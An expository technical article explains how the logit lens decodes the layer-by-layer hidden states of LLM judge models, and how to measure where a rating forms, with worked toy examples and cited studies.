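# Reading how a language model judge forms its rating, layer by layer, with the logit lens

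## How a judge model turns a text into a rating

A judge model is a language model that rates or compares texts. Users give it one or more texts, often written by another language model, and a description of what counts as good. It answers with a score or the label of the better text. This practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Developers use the answers to compare systems, rank models and generate preference data for training, as Mukherjee and Sitaram note in *Opening LLM Judges* (2026).

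A judge model computes its rating over dozens of layers. A technique called the logit lens decodes the model's state after each layer into words, so a researcher can follow the rating as it forms. The easiest way to see what the lens decodes is to trace one prompt through a judge from start to finish.

### From the prompt to the digit

In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) had judge models rate news summaries. Their prompt begins with instructions to act as an impartial evaluator and rate the summary on a stated criterion, replying with only a number from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). The article and the summary follow, and the prompt ends with the line "The rating is". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. If the judge follows the instructions, most of the probability after "The rating is" falls on the digits 1 to 5.

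The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*), while a single digit usually takes only one. The rating tokens are the tokens for the possible ratings, here "1" to "5".

Next, an embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the two judges that Vasava and Jiang studied. Each position in the prompt now has its own vector, and the model's layers (32 in both judges) change that vector by adding to it. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one position to another, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. With $h_\ell$ for the vector at some position after layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ for what attention and the MLP contribute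 there, *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) gives the update as a plain sum:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, and what a layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. The value of the stream at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state. A 32-layer judge that reads a 1,000-token prompt therefore produces 32,000 hidden states before it outputs a one-digit rating.

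After the last layer the model rescales the hidden state (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by their sum. In the notation of *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), where LN is the normalisation, $h_L$ the final hidden state and $W_U$ the unembedding, the output is

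$$y = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{LN}(h_L)\,W_U)$$

Each rating token has its own direction in the 4,096-dimensional space, and the digit "4" gets a high logit when the normalised hidden state has a large component along the direction for "4".

The model carries out this last step at every position, since each position predicts the token after it, but only one of these predictions gives the rating. Attention in these models lets a position draw only on itself and on earlier positions, so a position in the middle of the article holds no information about the summary, which comes later. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that, in models of this type, only the final position has access to the entire input, and its logits determine the next token. In a judge prompt, the final position is the rating position. The model may do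 a lot of relevant computation at other positions, for instance at a word in the summary that contradicts the article, but attention has to carry the result to the rating position before it can affect the digit.

### The most probable rating and the expected rating

There are two common ways to get a number out of the probabilities at the rating position. One is to take the most probable rating token, which is also what the user sees when the model always prints its top choice. The other is to take an average. For that, one first rescales the probabilities of the rating tokens so that they sum to one, which gives the conditional rating distribution $P(r)$, and then weights each rating by its share:

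$$E = \sum_{r=1}^{5} r \cdot P(r)$$

This is the expected rating, and Vasava and Jiang use it in part of their work. A model's vocabulary can also contain several tokens for the same answer, such as a word with and without a capital letter. For a judge that answers yes or no, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) therefore adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that can express each verdict before rescaling.

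Suppose a judge rates two summaries, and in both cases the five digits together get 0.80 of the probability, with the rest scattered over other tokens. In both cases the digit "4" gets 0.32. Dividing by 0.80 might give the following (the numbers are invented):

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most probable | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 4 | 3.75 |
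| Summary B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.10 |

Summaries A and B get the same rating if we use only the top token. The expected rating is much higher for A, because much of the probability for B is on low ratings. Using only the top token discards this difference, and *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main reason why a judge's scores and its direct comparisons contradict each other.

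The average also tends to agree better with people than the most probable rating does. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two for four judges on two benchmarks of preferred and dispreferred answers, and the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. Much of this advantage comes from ties. When Llama-3.1-8B scored answers from 1 to 9 on one of the benchmarks, its most probable ratings tied on 35% of the pairs, but the average was higher for the preferred answer in 69% of those ties. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that scores computed from the whole distribution usually beat scores from the single decoded token.

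A third option is to draw the rating at random according to its probability, but this adds noise. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, drew ten ratings per response from each of 12 judges. Only 70 to 80% of the draws matched the most frequent rating even for the steadiest judges, and 40 to 50% did for the weakest. The expected rating, by contrast, is the same every time for the same input.

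Rescaling hides how much of the total probability the digits hold. If they held only 0.02 between them, the conditional distribution could look as tidy as it does in the table, even though the model was about to write something else. In one of their experiments, Vasava and Jiang guard against this by discarding inputs for which the rating tokens do not get a substantial share of the probability.

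### Kinds of judges

The example so far is pointwise, meaning the judge is given one text and places it on a scale. A pairwise judge is given two texts in one prompt and picks the better one. The five rating tokens in the pointwise case have an order, so an average makes sense. A pairwise judge has two labels, say "A" and "B", and the natural quantity is the share of probability that goes to "A". Its verdict can also depend on which text came first, so researchers usually run each pair in both orders to measure this position bias or average it out. A single run cannot show whether a preference for "A" inside a pairwise judge is for the better text or for the first slot.

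Judges also differ in their training. Many are general models prompted to rate texts. Others have had further training for the job, and two of these, Themis and Prometheus 2, recur in the research on layers. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2024) built Themis by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on about 67,000 examples, selected from a corpus that combines 58 datasets of human ratings with ratings and analyses by GPT-4. Themis rates a single text and needs no reference answer. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) built Prometheus 2 from Mistral-7B. They trained one version to score single answers and another to choose between two, then merged the weights of both.

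Studies disagree on whether the extra training makes a better judge. Hu and colleagues report an average rank correlation with human ratings of 0.542 for Themis over six tasks, compared with 0.521 for the much larger GPT-4. Girrbach and colleagues found that specialised judges, including Prometheus, did no better than general models on pairwise benchmarks. The two fine-tuned judges are useful for studying layers because their weights are public, so a researcher can record every hidden state, which is impossible with a model available only through a company's interface. The models they were fine-tuned from are also public, so a researcher can run the same test on each model before it became a judge.

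### Why one digit is easier to study than a rationale

Many judges write an explanation before they give a score. Kim and colleagues trained Prometheus 2 to do so, and Themis was trained on examples in which GPT-4 had put an analysis before the rating. This makes it harder to find where the rating forms. The model runs once for every token it writes, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next run. By the time the judge reaches the score, it may have written that the summary is "mostly accurate but incomplete", and the digit then only has to match that sentence. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports this difficulty with a judge that had to fill in a reasoning field before its verdict. The verdict token copied a decision the judge had already written in its reasoning. Reading the layers at that token would mostly show the copying.

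Reasoning before rating also narrows the distribution of ratings. With ratings rescaled to 0–1, Wang and colleagues measured an average standard deviation of 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B's pointwise ratings after written reasoning and 0.101 without it. An immediate rating preserves more of the judge's uncertainty and takes only a single pass through the layers. It also suits the logit lens. In a workshop with 13 philosophy students, Lincroft and colleagues observed that the lens works best on prompts with one predictable next token.

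A judge told to answer with a single token may not begin with its verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, told pairwise judges to answer with exactly one character and checked whether the most probable first token was a verdict. Three Qwen3 models failed this check on 12 to 49% of the pairs in the main benchmark, while Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini failed on fewer than 3%. One can still compare the logits of the two labels in such cases, but the result means very little. Over 924 of these pairs, the verdict from this comparison changed 89.7% of the time when the two responses swapped places, nearly always because it favored whichever came first. When the same judges could write their answer out, the verdict changed 47.5% of the time. Some judges also opened with one letter and then reasoned to the other, on up to 5.5% of the pairs that had passed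 the check. These results concern pairwise judges of at most 8 billion parameters, and nobody should assume the percentages hold for 1 to 5 ratings. But with ratings too, one has to confirm that the model was going to put a rating at the rating position before reading anything there.

Vasava and Jiang had to prompt their judges to output a rating immediately. Themis gave its digit right after "The rating is", but Prometheus did so reliably only when the prompt included five worked examples. Girrbach and colleagues also had trouble with Prometheus, which did not follow their instruction to output only a rating, and their attempt to compute expected ratings from it failed completely. A prompt that forbids any explanation also departs from the format both judges were trained on. The results therefore show how the judges rate when they must answer immediately, which may differ from how they rate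 after writing a paragraph of analysis.

### Patching and probing

Activation patching, one of two other techniques used alongside the logit lens in this research, copies internal activations from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts and three runs. The first run completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the second completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt with one hidden state copied from the first run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that state was enough to produce the difference between the answers. For a judge, one prompt can contain a sound summary and the other the same summary with an error. If the expected ratings are 4.2 and 2.6, and a patch from the first run into the second raises the rating to 3.8, the patch has restored (3.8 − 2.6) / (4.2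 − 2.6), or 75%, of the difference.

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a label from hidden states. Girrbach and colleagues trained linear probes on states at the rating position to predict the quality of a response, and *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) used probes to predict, before a pairwise judge gave its verdict, whether swapping the answers would reverse it. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the judge uses it. Testing for use requires an intervention such as patching. Mukherjee and Sitaram caution that even if changing a state changes the verdict, this does not prove that the judge relied on the same information to reach its original verdict.

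These methods are needed because the output, a digit or at best a handful of probabilities computed after the last layer, reveals so little. Suppose a judge gives a summary a 2. It may have represented the summary as poor a third of the way through its layers and used the rest to turn that assessment into the token "2", or it may have had nothing like a rating until shortly before the end. An early rating also need not look like a digit. It could lie along a direction in the residual stream that later layers use as a signal for "poor summary", even though the unembedding, which the model normally applies only to the final state, maps it to no digit. We therefore need to find out both at which layer the rating exists and in what form.

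## How the logit lens decodes a hidden state

A language model applies its final normalisation and unembedding once, after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same two operations to the hidden state after an earlier layer, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Lincroft and colleagues explain this result to beginners as the prediction the model would make if it had to output one at that layer.

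The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the decoded distributions moved closer to the model's final answer from layer to layer, with few reversals. Training does not guarantee this, because it rewards only the prediction after the last layer, and earlier states need not make sense as words. The earliest layers often decode to tokens that seem unrelated to the text.

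### The procedure

For a judge whose prompt ends with "The rating is", a researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Run the judge once on the whole prompt and save the hidden state at the rating position after every layer.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation to each saved state.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding to get one logit per token.
4. Turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax.
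5. Pick out the rating tokens. Their sum is the rating-token mass, and rescaling them gives the conditional rating distribution and the expected rating for that layer.

Steps 2 to 4 are the model's own output formula with $h_\ell$, the state after layer $\ell$, in place of the final state $h_L$:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\,W_U)$$

Papers that treat the state as a column vector put the matrix first and write $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$, which is the same calculation.

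The logit lens needs no training, and a single run of a 32-layer judge gives 32 readings per text. The last reading has to match the judge's actual output, which makes it a useful check on the code. The lens can also decode the state before the first layer, and *Beyond the Surface* (Lai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) includes that state when combining all depths into one score. In Llama and Mistral models, this state is only the embedding of the last prompt token, so its reading at the rating position is the same for every summary.

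### Why an earlier state can be decoded

The residual stream is a running sum, so the final state equals the state after layer $\ell$ plus everything that later attention and MLP blocks add:

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

Belrose and colleagues derive the lens by setting the sum on the right to zero. The reading after layer 20 is therefore what the model would output if layers 21 to 32 added nothing at that position. Those layers do add something, and nobody trained the judge to work without them, so the reading does not show that the judge has "decided" on that output by layer 20.

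The sum also explains why the readings tend to make sense, since whatever an early layer writes along the direction for "4" stays in the stream by default. If every layer instead rotated the whole vector, the model could compute the same outputs, but its intermediate states would decode to nonsense. A layer that can only add to the stream would have to cancel the old vector and write the rotated one, which takes a lot of extra computation without improving the outputs. Real models do change how they represent things from layer to layer, though, and the tuned lens adds a trained correction for this.

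The derivation assumes that each layer normalises a copy of the state before working on it and leaves the stream itself as a plain sum. Belrose and colleagues note that most leading models have this design. The alternative design normalises the stream after each addition, so a layer that added nothing would still change the state.

Nor does one have to drop all the later layers. When the plain lens failed on a family of models called GPT-Neo, nostalgebraist tried keeping the last layer and skipping only those in between. With $F_L$ for what the last layer adds, the logits become

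$$\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell))\,W_U$$

Belrose and colleagues report that this helped only partly. It would also complicate a study of judges, because a digit in the reading might come from the last layer rather than the state under study.

### A worked example

In a small example, a model's hidden states have two entries and its vocabulary has three tokens. The unembedding gives "2" the direction (2, 0), "4" the direction (0, 2) and "the" the direction (1, 1). The final normalisation is RMS normalisation, used in Llama and Mistral models, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Real models then multiply each entry by a learned gain, which we set to 1 here.

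Suppose the state at the rating position after some middle layer is (1, 3). Its root mean square is $\sqrt{(1+9)/2} \approx 2.24$, so the normalised state is (0.45, 1.34). Each logit is the dot product of this vector with a token's direction, so the logit for "4" is 2 × 1.34 = 2.68. After the softmax, "4" gets 63% of the probability.

The later layers add (4, 0), which makes the final state (5, 3). Dividing this by its root mean square, 4.12, gives the normalised state (1.21, 0.73). The most likely token is now "2", with a probability of 50%.

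| State | Logit of "2" | Logit of "4" | Logit of "the" | Probability of "2" | Probability of "4" | Probability of "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 0.89 | 2.68 | 1.79 | 11% | 63% | 26% |
| (5, 3) | 2.43 | 1.46 | 1.94 | 50% | 19% | 31% |

If we rescale the probabilities of the two digits to sum to one, the expected rating falls from 3.71 in the middle of this model to 2.55 at its output. The top digit changes from 4 to 2, which is the rating the user sees.

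The logit of "4" fell from 2.68 to 1.46 even though the second entry of the state stayed at 3, so no layer subtracted anything from the direction of "4". The addition made the state longer, and normalisation rescales every state to the same length, so the unchanged entry is smaller after normalisation. When the lens shows a lower logit for "4" from one layer of a judge to the next, the layer in between may have subtracted nothing from that direction. It may even have added something unrelated to ratings, since a large addition in any direction shrinks the contributions of the existing entries toward zero.

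The probability of "4" would also have dropped if its logit had stayed at 2.68, because the logit of "2" rose. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, deal with this problem in a task that resembles rating, where models count the letters in a word and answer with a digit. They track the evidence for the correct digit by taking its logit and subtracting the average logit of the two strongest wrong digits. This difference is linear in the vector that enters the unembedding, so it can be split into contributions from different parts of the model that add up to the total, which is impossible with probabilities. They use a difference in probability only to show how far the correct digit is behind the model's actual answer. In the toy model, the logit of "4" minus the logit of "2" falls from 1.79 to −0.97.

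### Which position to read

The lens works at any position, but most positions do not predict a rating. At the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, Lincroft and colleagues decoded the state after layer 20 and found "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. Neither word comes next in the sentence. They reflect what the model has retrieved about the tower, perhaps for use at later positions.

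Decoding a judge's hidden state at a wrong name in the summary might likewise show something about that name, but a digit decoded there would more likely be a guess at the summary's next word than a rating. Vasava and Jiang therefore read the final position of the prompt, and Lai and colleagues read the position after "Score:". If the software wraps the prompt in a chat format that adds tokens after it, the rating position moves to the last of those tokens, and still decoding at "is" or "Score:" would read the wrong state.

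### Which tokens count as a rating

Some vocabularies have one token for "4" and another for " 4" with a leading space, each with its own direction in the unembedding. A model with such a vocabulary would normally continue "The rating is" with " 4". If researchers look up "4" instead, they may find almost no probability on ratings at any layer and conclude that the rating never appears. Other vocabularies always split the space from the digit, so the first token after "is" may be a bare space, with the rating one position later. The simplest safeguard is to check which tokens the judge outputs and read those. Adding up the probabilities of different tokens for the same rating also works, provided all of them would be valid answers at that position.

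A rating of "10" is harder to decode because some vocabularies split it into "1" and "0", so the worst and best ratings on a scale from 1 to 10 begin with the same token. If "1" has a probability of 0.6 at the rating position, the lens does not show which of the two the judge is about to give. *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) handles the same problem with names by averaging the probabilities of all the tokens in a name, because using only the first can lose information and cause conflicts between names like "United Kingdom" and "United States". Averaging would not help with ratings, because the average for "10" would still include the shared "1", and "0" is never the first token of a rating. It is easier to avoid the problem by using a single-digit scale, such as the 1 to 9 in the prompt of Lai and colleagues.

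The answer format also determines which tokens are relevant. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave Gemma-3-12B two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when the same question asked for a yes or no. A lens reading over the five digits describes the judge only under the rating prompt, and the same state may not favor the matching word under the yes-or-no prompt.

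Finally, one can take the softmax over the whole vocabulary or over the rating tokens alone. Lai and colleagues use only the rating tokens for their final score, which gives the conditional rating distribution directly. In the toy model, leaving out "the" raises the probability of "4" in the middle layer from 63% to 86%. At an early layer of a real judge, the digits together may have only a millionth of the probability, so checking whether a rating has appeared at all requires the probabilities over the whole vocabulary.

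### Whether to normalise

Vasava and Jiang apply the final normalisation before the unembedding, as do Mukherjee and Sitaram in their study of pairwise judges. The formula in Lai and colleagues multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding directly. In the toy model, skipping normalisation raises the probability of "4" from 63% to 87% in the middle state and of "2" from 50% to 87% in the final state. The expected rating rises from 3.71 to 3.96 in the middle state and falls from 2.55 to 2.04 in the final state.

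RMS normalisation with all gains at 1 doesn't change which token is most probable, because it divides every logit by the same positive number. The most probable token can change with a real model's learned gains, which stretch some entries of the hidden state more than others, or with the older layer normalisation, which also subtracts the mean of the entries. Without normalisation, scaling up a hidden state makes the distribution sharper, so a judge could appear to become more certain from one layer to the next only because its hidden states had grown.

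Lai and colleagues add up the logits of all layers before taking a softmax. They keep the differences in scale because, they argue, normalising first would give too much weight to less important layers. That may well produce a better score, but a formula for what one layer's state would yield as an output should include the normalisation, because the model itself applies it.

Some software returns the last hidden state already normalised, and normalising it again would apply the learned gains twice. Datta and colleagues skip normalisation when a vector has just come out of a normalisation layer.

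### A whole state, one component or a difference

So far the lens has decoded whole hidden states, which contain everything earlier layers added at that position. Datta and colleagues decode the state at two points in each layer, before attention and before the MLP, to see whether attention or the MLP changed the reading.

We can measure a component's contribution more directly by projecting only what it added. In the toy model, the later layers added (4, 0) to the earlier state (1, 3). We have to divide both parts by the root mean square of the complete final state, 4.12, for their contributions to sum to the model's real logits. The addition then contributes 1.94 to the logit of "2" and nothing to the logit of "4", while the earlier state contributes 0.49 and 1.46. The sums match the final logits in the table, up to rounding. This technique is called direct logit attribution. *Sparse Readout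 Prism* (2026) uses it to break down how much each layer contributes to the margin between two actions, "verify" and "assume".

Normalising the component by itself treats it as if it were the entire state. Decoded this way, the vector (4, 0) gives "2" a probability of 77%, although the model as a whole gives "2" only 50%. This doesn't measure the component's influence on the output, because a component can point clearly to one rating and still have little influence if the rest of the state is much longer.

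The third option is to project the difference between two states. For a judge, one could subtract the state for a summary with an error from the state for the same summary without it. The ratings with the highest logits would then be the ones that the correct summary's state promotes most relative to the faulty one's, and the judge may not give either summary those ratings. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) projects a related kind of vector, which makes a model better at detecting errors when added to its hidden states. The paper multiplies the unnormalised vector by the unembedding and lists the top tokens, which include "Nope", "Wait" and several Chinese words for "but".

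Leaving out the normalisation makes sense here because RMS normalisation ignores a vector's length. With it, a difference of (0.004, 0) between two summaries' hidden states would decode to "2" with the same 77% probability as a difference of (4, 0). An error that barely affected the judge's hidden state would then look as important as one that changed its rating.

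## How the layer at which a rating appears is measured

Plotting the probability that the lens gives to each digit from "1" to "5" against the layer produces five curves. Vasava and Jiang draw such a set of curves for every type of error they insert into summaries. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, apply the lens to multiple-choice questions and add a curve for the most probable token outside the answer letters. This curve shows the layer at which an answer letter becomes more probable than every other token.

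Sets of curves are hard to compare across judges, so researchers usually reduce each set to a single layer. They do this in at least three ways, which can give very different layers for the same judge.

### From five curves to one layer

Vasava and Jiang use the crystallisation depth, the layer at which the probabilities of the rating tokens increase most from the previous layer. It can be measured for one rating or for the sum of all five. The two measurements usually give the same layer when every digit starts near zero, but they differ if a late layer moves probability from "3" to "2", because this raises the probability of "2" without changing the sum.

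Mukherjee and Sitaram use the lens decoding depth, the earliest layer at which the lens reading matches the judge's final verdict. They give it as a fraction of the model's depth so that judges with different numbers of layers can be compared. (Their causal decision depth is a separate quantity, which requires replacing hidden states.)

The top choice can match the output at one layer and change at a later one, so a stricter measure is the first layer from which the top choice stays the same until the output. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) calls this saturation, and *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) calls it the settling layer. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) shows examples in Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model.

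The curves below are invented for a ten-layer judge that outputs "3". Ratings "1", "4" and "5" get no probability, and "2" is the most probable rating in layers 1 and 2.

| Layer | Probability of "2" | Probability of "3" | Sum | Top rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 | 0.0030 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 2 |
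| 7 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 3 |

The top rating first matches the output at layer 4, so the lens decoding depth is 0.4. The steepest rise is at layer 7, whether we use the sum or either digit alone. The top rating settles at layer 9. Depending on its definition, a paper could correctly report that this judge's rating appears 40%, 70% or 90% of the way through the model.

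The match at layer 4 looks like luck, since "2" is back on top for the next four layers. Lucky matches are common when there are few possible answers. If the top digit were random at each of ten uninformative layers, at least one of them would match the output 89% of the time. Real layers are not independent, which can make accidental matches even more common. For example, if the early layers of a pairwise judge decode to "A" for every pair, then every pair with the final verdict "A" matches at the first layer. Accidental matches can only make the lens decoding depth too early, so a late value is more trustworthy than an early one.

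The settling layer has the opposite problem. If "2" and "3" are almost tied, a tiny change in the last layer can swap them, and the rating then counts as settling at the last layer even though the expected rating has barely moved. Texts on the border between two ratings will tend to settle late for this reason alone.

Settling also concerns only the top choice, while the expected rating depends on the other digits too. Lioubashevski and colleagues decoded 60,000 tokens of news text in GPT-2 XL and found that the most probable token tended to settle first, then the second most probable, and so on. If the same holds for digits in a judge, the expected rating will still be changing after the top rating has settled. The researchers found the same order, but weaker, in a GPT-2 XL with random weights, so the order alone is not evidence that a judge picks a rating before considering the alternatives.

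The crystallisation depth does not take into account which rating is ahead. In the table, the steepest rise comes two layers before the top rating settles, but it can also come after. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-2 roughly has the correct next token by its middle layers, and that later layers mostly raise its probability.

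### Readiness to print a digit and preference among digits

The probability of a rating mixes two quantities, which we can separate by writing it as a product:

$$P(r) = M \cdot P(r \mid \text{rating}), \qquad M = \sum_{k=1}^{5} P(k)$$

Here $M$ is the rating-token mass, and $P(r \mid \text{rating})$, the conditional rating distribution, gives rating $r$'s share of it. The mass measures how ready the model is to print any digit, and the shares show which digit it would print.

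Suppose a middle layer gives the ratings 1 to 5 these probabilities:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 0.00005 | 0.00003 | 0.00002 | 0.001 |
| Share | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1 |

On a plot with an axis from 0 to 1, all five digits' curves are indistinguishable from zero. Yet "2" already has 80% of the digits' total probability, and the expected rating is 2.07. If that total rises from 0.001 to 0.9 by the last layer and each digit's share stays the same, the probability of "2" rises 900-fold, from 0.0008 to 0.72, without any change in the preference among the digits.

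A share cannot exceed 1, so if a rating starts with a 20% share, a stronger preference can increase its probability at most fivefold. Any further increase must come from the mass. When all five curves lie near zero for most of the model and then one rises sharply, the plot mostly shows the model becoming ready to print a digit. The preference may have formed at the same layer or much earlier.

To tell whether a model is undecided, one has to compare the target token with its main rivals at the same layer, because the target's probability curve can be flat even when the model strongly prefers the target to those rivals. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studies why negative instructions to a model backfire, tracks the probability of a target word through 28 layers. The probability is close to zero in layers 0 to 21, and the paper infers that the model has not yet "decided" on any token.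 By the same reasoning, the judge in our example would be undecided, despite its strong preference for "2".

Wiegreffe and colleagues found that mass and preference came from different parts of a real model, the 32-layer Olmo 0724 7B Instruct. The MLPs raised the logits of all four answer letters by about the same amount, while attention, mainly in layers 26, 27 and 29, produced the gap between the chosen letter and the others. The two quantities also responded differently to worked examples in the prompt. With three examples, the chosen letter got nearly all the probability. Without any, it did not, although the model's accuracy was similar. The examples seem to have taught the model the answer format more than how to choose an answer. The same may be true of the five worked examples that Prometheus needed to reliably start with a digit.

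The mass also depends on which tokens one counts. When the prompt labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's middle-to-late layers first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the correct letters only at layer 29. A researcher who added up only the four valid letters would have seen a low mass and missed the earlier shift towards answering with a letter. This did not happen with the labels 1 to 4, which suggests that ordinary rating scales may avoid the problem.

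Even at the output, a rating's probability may give little information about the other ratings. When *Cherry-pick Override* told a judge to answer with a single letter, the most likely alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation and fragments of text. The other three verdicts had log probabilities between −24 and −30, which is less than one in ten billion. Small changes in the chosen letter's probability would therefore reflect changes in the probability of punctuation and text fragments.

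When the mass is tiny, however, the shares are easy to over-interpret, because they can favor one digit even if the hidden state contains nothing about the quality of the text. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Wiegreffe and colleagues saw a fairly strong preference for "A" at layer 20 of 28 and suggest that it may just reflect how frequent the token is. So if the middle layer in our example gives "2" an 80% share for one summary, we should compare other summaries. If good and bad summaries all get about 80%, the layer has a fixed bias toward "2". The share is a sign that the judge has begun to rate the text only if it changes with the text, in the same direction as the final rating.

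### How softmax sharpens a gradual change

A steep curve suggests that something important happens at one particular layer. But softmax can produce a steep curve from a perfectly steady process. Take a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the smallest of those in the models that *Silent Dissent* (2026) studies. Let every token start with a logit of 0, and let one rating token gain exactly 1 per layer while all the others stay at 0. After layer $z$ its logit is $z$ and its probability is

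$$p = \frac{e^{z}}{e^{z} + 128{,}255}$$

| Layer and logit | Probability over the whole vocabulary | Share among the five ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0008% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.006% | 65% |
| 4 | 0.04% | 93% |
| 8 | 2% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 15% | over 99.9% |
| 12 | 56% | over 99.9% |
| 14 | 90% | over 99.9% |

The probability stays close to zero for eight layers and then jumps from 15% to 90% in four layers. It rises most steeply at layer 12, so that would be the crystallisation depth, even though layer 12 added no more than any other layer. The token has been the most probable in the whole vocabulary since layer 1, so the lens decoding depth and the settling layer are both 1. Its share of the probability among the five ratings rises most steeply at layer 2. The same straight-line increase therefore puts crystallisation at layer 2 or layer 12, depending only on whether the softmax includes the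 rest of the vocabulary.

We can see why by looking at the log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. For any token, they equal its logit minus a term that combines the logits of all the others:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = z - \log\sum_{\text{others}} e^{z_j}$$

If the log-odds rise steadily, the probability rises fastest around 50%. In our example this happens when the logit passes log 128,255, or about 11.8. The largest vocabulary in *Silent Dissent* has 262,144 tokens, which would move the fastest rise to layer 13. In a real model the other tokens do not all have a logit of 0, and a few tokens with high logits usually matter more than the size of the vocabulary. A layer that lowers those logits can sharply raise the probability of the digits without writing anything in the digits' direction.

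Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn of the same effect in patching experiments, where adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value. In their GPT-2 medium example, a modest increase in the logit difference around layer 17 appears as a jump in probability, while a measure based on the token's rank jumps around layer 15. The choice of measure can also change which part of a model looks important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that in patching experiments on GPT-2 XL, the last token of a subject's name stood out much more when measured by probability than by logit difference.

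Softmax also hides changes when the probability is near 100%. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) calculates that raising a probability from 99% to 99.9999% requires an increase of 9.22 in the logit. If the logit rose by one per layer, the probability curve would look flat for more than nine layers.

### Which curves to report

To show when a rating appears, a study should plot the rating-token mass at each layer, preferably on a logarithmic scale so that readers can tell 0.001 from 0.000001. The mass at the last layer also shows whether the judge was going to answer with a rating at all. Villuri and colleagues recommend a related check, measuring how often a judge's first token is a verdict, which takes one run per prompt and no human labels.

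The conditional rating distribution, or at least the expected rating, belongs in a separate plot, with one curve for texts the judge ends up rating high and another for those it rates low. The layer where these curves separate is better evidence that a rating is forming than the layer where the mass rises.

Finally, the study should report differences between the logits of ratings. The difference between two ratings' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the total mass cancels out. In the example with a total mass of 0.001, the logit of "2" exceeds that of "1" by log 8, or 2.08, and the difference is still 2.08 after the mass rises to 0.9. Logit differences also avoid the sharpening that softmax causes. Heimersheim and Nanda trust them most when measures disagree, but point out that a difference can grow because one answer's logit rises or because the other's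 falls, so the individual logits need checking too. Wiegreffe and colleagues report both logits and probabilities, partly because the scale of logits varies between models.

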